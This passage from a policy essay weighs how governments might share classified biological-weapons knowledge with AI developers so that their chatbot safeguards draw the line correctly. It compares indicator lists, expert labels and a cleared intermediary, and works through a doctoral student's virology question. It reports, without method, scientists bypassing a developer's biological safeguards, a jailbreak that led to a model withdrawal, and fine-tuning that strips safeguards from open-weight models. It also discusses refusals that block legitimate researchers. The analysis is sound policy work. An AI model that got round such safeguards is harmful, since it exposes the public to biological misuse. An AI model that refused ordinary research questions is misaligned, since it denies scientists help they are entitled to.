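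Developers can also improve their safeguards a lot without hurting legitimate users. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on BioTIER's dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to the harmless questions hardly changed.

A harder problem is that the same answer may be fine for one person and dangerous for another, so a rule based only on content will always block some legitimate users or help some dangerous ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including its regional restrictions. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. Classified weapons knowledge would not have helped the company decide whether to give them access.

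For that reason, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes its restrictions. The exact placement of the boundary would then matter less, because a developer could be strict with anonymous users without shutting out virologists. Marshall and colleagues point out, however, that people share passwords, institutions supervise their staff to different standards, and verifying someone's identity doesn't show that their intentions are good.

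Biology also changes faster. NNSA's list could remain useful for years because the basic physics of a bomb is settled, but a new laboratory technique could make a biological list incomplete within months. Marshall and colleagues expect to revise their own categories periodically. If a government shared a biological list once and never updated it, developers' safeguards would slowly become less accurate. A biological channel would therefore need permanent staff, as Hersman proposes.

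### What a biological list would give away

Marshall and colleagues withheld the name of the subject on which most models failed for safety, presumably because naming it would tell people what to ask. So even a list that civilians write from unclassified knowledge can be too sensitive to publish.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) discusses this kind of risk as an attention hazard, in which a disclosure may draw notice to something dangerous even without instructions. It divides the results of biological safety tests into those that developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. An indicator list would fit best in the middle group.

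Naming a pathogen would usually reveal little, because the government already publishes its list of the most strictly regulated ones. Methods and combinations would be more sensitive. According to FedScoop, the Department of Homeland Security recommended in 2024 that the government create standards for language models in the form of questions or lines of questioning, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers. That would give developers something close to an indicator list, but the questions that helped them most would also reveal the most.

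An agency could hide a sensitive entry among decoys. If it mixed one real entry with nine harmless but equally plausible ones, a thief picking at random would have a one-in-ten chance of finding the real one, but the developer would needlessly block nine subjects. Using 99 decoys would reduce the thief's chance to one in a hundred but needlessly block 99 subjects. Few outsiders might notice the loss in nuclear weapons physics, but in virology each decoy could block someone's doctoral research or vaccine project, so the same amount of concealment would do much more harm.

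Officials would have few precedents to follow in biology. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), published by RAND's Meselson Center, explained that institutions lacked clear guidance on handling hazardous biological information without holding back research. NNSA, by contrast, could draw on decades of practice in deciding what to say about nuclear weapons.

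### Giving companies access

Heidy Khlaaf doubts that Claude had nuclear secrets to give away. She also objects to the partnership because she worries about largely unregulated private companies getting access to very sensitive national security data. The two objections are compatible, because a company might gain access to secrets through a safeguard it never needed.

As far as anyone outside knows, Anthropic received only an indicator list and comments on its tests, so Khlaaf's worry applies less to that arrangement than to one that showed company staff the underlying secrets. But even a shareable list becomes harder to protect as more organisations hold it. Suppose each holder has an independent 1% chance of leaking the list in any year. The chance of at least one leak over five years would then be:

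| Holders | Chance of a leak within five years |
|---|---|
| The agency and one company | 10% |
| The agency and six companies | 30% |
| The agency, six companies and 50 small developers | 94% |

The 1% is invented, but any small figure would give a similar pattern. A list that reached every developer who might need it would eventually become public.

Information from the list could also leak through a classifier trained on it. Fortune (2026) describes a related danger inside intelligence agencies, which limit leaks by telling each person only what they need to know. Former CIA analyst Brian Raymond warned that if every analyst's AI assistant could draw on all the agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". A company could reduce the risk by keeping the classifier on its own servers and limiting how many test questions anyone could submit.

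Hersman accepts much of this worry. She thinks spreading sensitive information widely through AI companies is neither realistic nor appropriate, especially where staff are not American citizens. Her centre would have a small core of cleared experts, who would occasionally brief others. For everyone else, it would write "tear line" versions of its reports, which omit the most sensitive parts so that people with lower clearances, or none, can read them.

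The law also discourages sharing in the other direction. Hersman notes that a laboratory that passes on controlled findings about weapons can face civil penalties or criminal charges. A company that found an alarming biological answer might therefore tell nobody, even though the answer would not be born secret. She suggests legal protection for companies that share in good faith.

SecureBio shows that a tester can work closely with companies without trusting them completely. For its private tests, SecureBio doesn't share the solutions or scoring details with developers, and it reports only overall scores so that developers can't tune a model to particular tasks. It also keeps some tasks from everyone outside the organisation. When it isn't sure whether a finding is too hazardous to publish, it may consult academics, civil society groups and governments. Officials can then warn SecureBio about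 the finding without explaining why, but only when SecureBio asks.

### Relying on one government

A government can stop supplying the boundary. Salem reported that the February 2026 order against Anthropic led the Department of Energy to review its work with the company. In June the government made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for 18 days over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Hersman calls the way officials handled it "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" and thinks trust between the two sides is running low. A company in that position might hesitate to show officials its most worrying test results.

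She proposes separating the centre from law enforcement and regulation. Officials could not punish companies based on what those companies told them, and the government and companies would both help govern the centre. These rules would prevent some abuses, but they could not stop a president from ordering agencies to cut off a company altogether.

Governments could also favour some companies. A developer that knows precisely where the line is can refuse fewer harmless questions without taking more risk, which is commercially valuable. The industry's own information-sharing arrangements would not make up for unequal access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes an agreement that lets companies share information about chemical, biological and other threats, but only with other signatories, and the forum has only six member firms.

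Congress has considered requiring every large developer to take part. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text, on congress.wiki, calls for "standardized and classified testing", with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that don't comply. Universal testing would be fairer than private invitations, but a test result alone wouldn't show a developer where to set the boundary for its safeguards. The bill also wouldn't cover developers below its computing threshold.

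Foreign governments would have their own reasons for suspicion. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons but allows defensive research, and it has no inspectors to tell the two apart. The Soviet Union hid its weapons programme behind civilian institutes. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects, including one that had built a copy of a Soviet device, and arms control experts disagreed about whether the treaty allowed them. More recently, Russia accused the United States of running weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, but most countries did not accept the claim.

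The United States has renounced biological weapons, so a detailed secret list of what makes one work might lead other countries to ask how it obtained the knowledge. Even if the list came entirely from old records, intelligence and legitimate defensive work, the government would find that hard to prove without publishing the list. The nuclear arrangement doesn't raise this problem in the same form, because everybody knows that NNSA maintains nuclear weapons and understands how to make them. CSET warns more generally that excessive secrecy about what advanced AI models can do would risk international mistrust.

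Putting a civilian agency in charge would help somewhat. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants CAISI to lead biological evaluations with agencies that know the subject, and to put pandemic-level risks first. Jassi Pannu, who works there, asked Congress to let CAISI define which biological AI models are dangerous enough to need attention (Pannu 2025). Neither proposal requires a secret list, though Pannu's covers only a narrow group of specialised models, not chatbot conversations.

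Other groups are trying to depend less on any single government. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is developing ways to compare biological tests across organisations and countries. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), AI safety experts at an international meeting in London in April 2026 urged states to recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a shared threat. States may well do so, and even agree on a public benchmark, long before they agree to share intelligence.

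### Four possible designs

Without such a channel, developers would still have civilian tests such as BioTIER. GovAI recommends that every company report results on the same benchmarks, including how many harmless questions its safeguards block, which would make these tests more useful. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* goes further and proposes that government define the safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them. Either approach could work without the government sharing classified information.

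Alternatively, cleared biologists could label questions that developers send them, or a government could write an indicator list and share it. The fourth possibility is a cleared intermediary such as Hersman's centre. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes something similar. It recommends making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the government's hub for information about AI risks, with channels to industry at suitable levels of classification. It also recommends a reserve corps of cleared experts whom the government could call on.

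| Design | Accuracy | Number of holders | Dependence on one government | Reach to small and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | Good on published science, blind to secret intelligence | No new holders of government secrets | Little | Wide, if testers share their benchmarks |
| Expert labels only | Good on the cases submitted, poor on anything nobody asks about | Experts hold the reasons; developers hold the verdicts | High, since labels stop when cooperation stops | Narrow, because experts' time is limited |
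| Shared indicator list | Good at first, but ages quickly | Every developer that receives it | Moderate, since a company can keep using an old list | Wide in principle, but each new holder adds risk |
| Cleared intermediary | Potentially the best, if it combines secret and civilian knowledge | A small cleared staff | High, unless companies and allies share control | Moderate, if its rules let small developers apply |

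For open-weight models, which people can download and change, any of these designs would have to take effect before release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that further training has stripped the safeguards from such models and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents. A developer could use a list or labels to remove dangerous documents from the training data, but not to control what people do later. Some makers of biological AI models voluntarily left out virology data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), but others can add it back if it is still online.

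The intermediary looks like the best of the four options for biology, but with a narrower job than NNSA had. Civilian experts can draw most of the boundary, explain their decisions and revise them openly. The intermediary would step in only where classified intelligence shows that the experts have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. That would keep the number of secrets small and leave developers with a working safeguard if the government withdrew.

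An intermediary would have serious drawbacks. Clearances take a long time, and Hersman expects the pool of cleared company staff to remain small. For allies, she proposes a network rather than a joint centre, which she thinks would take too long to negotiate, so the intermediary would still depend on Washington at first. And if civilian experts already know nearly everything relevant to the boundary, the intermediary would cost a lot and add very little. A trial period could test this. If the intermediary changed only a handful of labels in a year, and cleared outside reviewers found most of those changes unimportant, the government could close it.

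### An ordinary virology question

Suppose a doctoral student asks a chatbot why two published studies of the same animal virus reached different results, and which to trust. Any university library has both studies. A government reviewer asks the chatbot's developer to block this question and others like it, but can't say why.

The reviewer may know that a weapons programme is stuck on this discrepancy. He may also be mistaken, or overly cautious because nobody will blame him for one more refusal. The developer can't tell which, and thousands of students, vets and vaccine researchers may ask something similar every month.

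Without a channel, the request would have no official standing, so the developer would probably judge the question by its civilian rules, find it harmless or at least suitable for a verified scientist, and answer it. The developer could explain that decision to anyone who asked. But if the reviewer was right, the weapons programme could get the answer too.

A reviewer who only labels cases would mark the question "concerning", and the developer would need to know which similar questions the label covers. The developer could send back three variations: one about another virus, one about only one of the studies, and one that asks for no recommendation. Labels for these would show which part of the question mattered, which comes close to revealing the reason for concern, so a careful reviewer might refuse to give them. The developer would then have to choose between blocking one wording, which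 anyone could rephrase, and blocking the whole subject.

With a shared indicator list, the request would arrive as a new entry, perhaps under a heading as broad as "conflicting results on animal viruses". The developer could retrain its classifier without asking anything further and exempt users whose universities vouched for them, so the student might still get her answer. But every other company with the list would probably make the same change, so one reviewer's mistake would spread across the industry. Marshall and colleagues want developers to share a minimum definition of dangerous content, but warn that uniform rules can create shared blind spots.

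An intermediary's staff could hear the reason for a restriction and ask whether a narrower one would be enough. They might decide that the model can explain the disagreement in general terms and leave out one detail, or that the model can answer while the developer watches for accounts that ask a series of related questions. They would then give the developer the instruction without the reason.

Developers could also get a second opinion. Suppose 60% of unexplained requests are justified, and that a second cleared reviewer agrees with 90% of the justified requests and 20% of the unjustified ones. If the second reviewer agrees with a request, the chance that it is justified rises to 0.54/0.62, or 87%. If the reviewer disagrees, the chance falls to 0.06/0.38, or 16%. Either result would help the developer decide without revealing the secret. The second opinion is much less informative if both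 reviewers rely on the same intelligence report, as the error over Iraq's laboratories suggests.

A restriction that nobody is allowed to explain should also expire, perhaps after six months, unless the intermediary renews it. Otherwise the developer might keep refusing to answer the student's question long after the weapons programme had solved its problem or given up.

If only one company's model blocked the question, people could still ask the others. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 questions that BioTIER's experts thought models should refuse to answer for ordinary users, though the test did not measure whether the answers were correct. If all the leading companies blocked the student's question at once, a weapons programme that regularly tested chatbots might notice that several had stopped answering it in the same week. It would then know which discrepancy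 the government cared about. The intermediary could make the pattern harder to spot by having companies introduce the restriction at different times, along with their routine changes.
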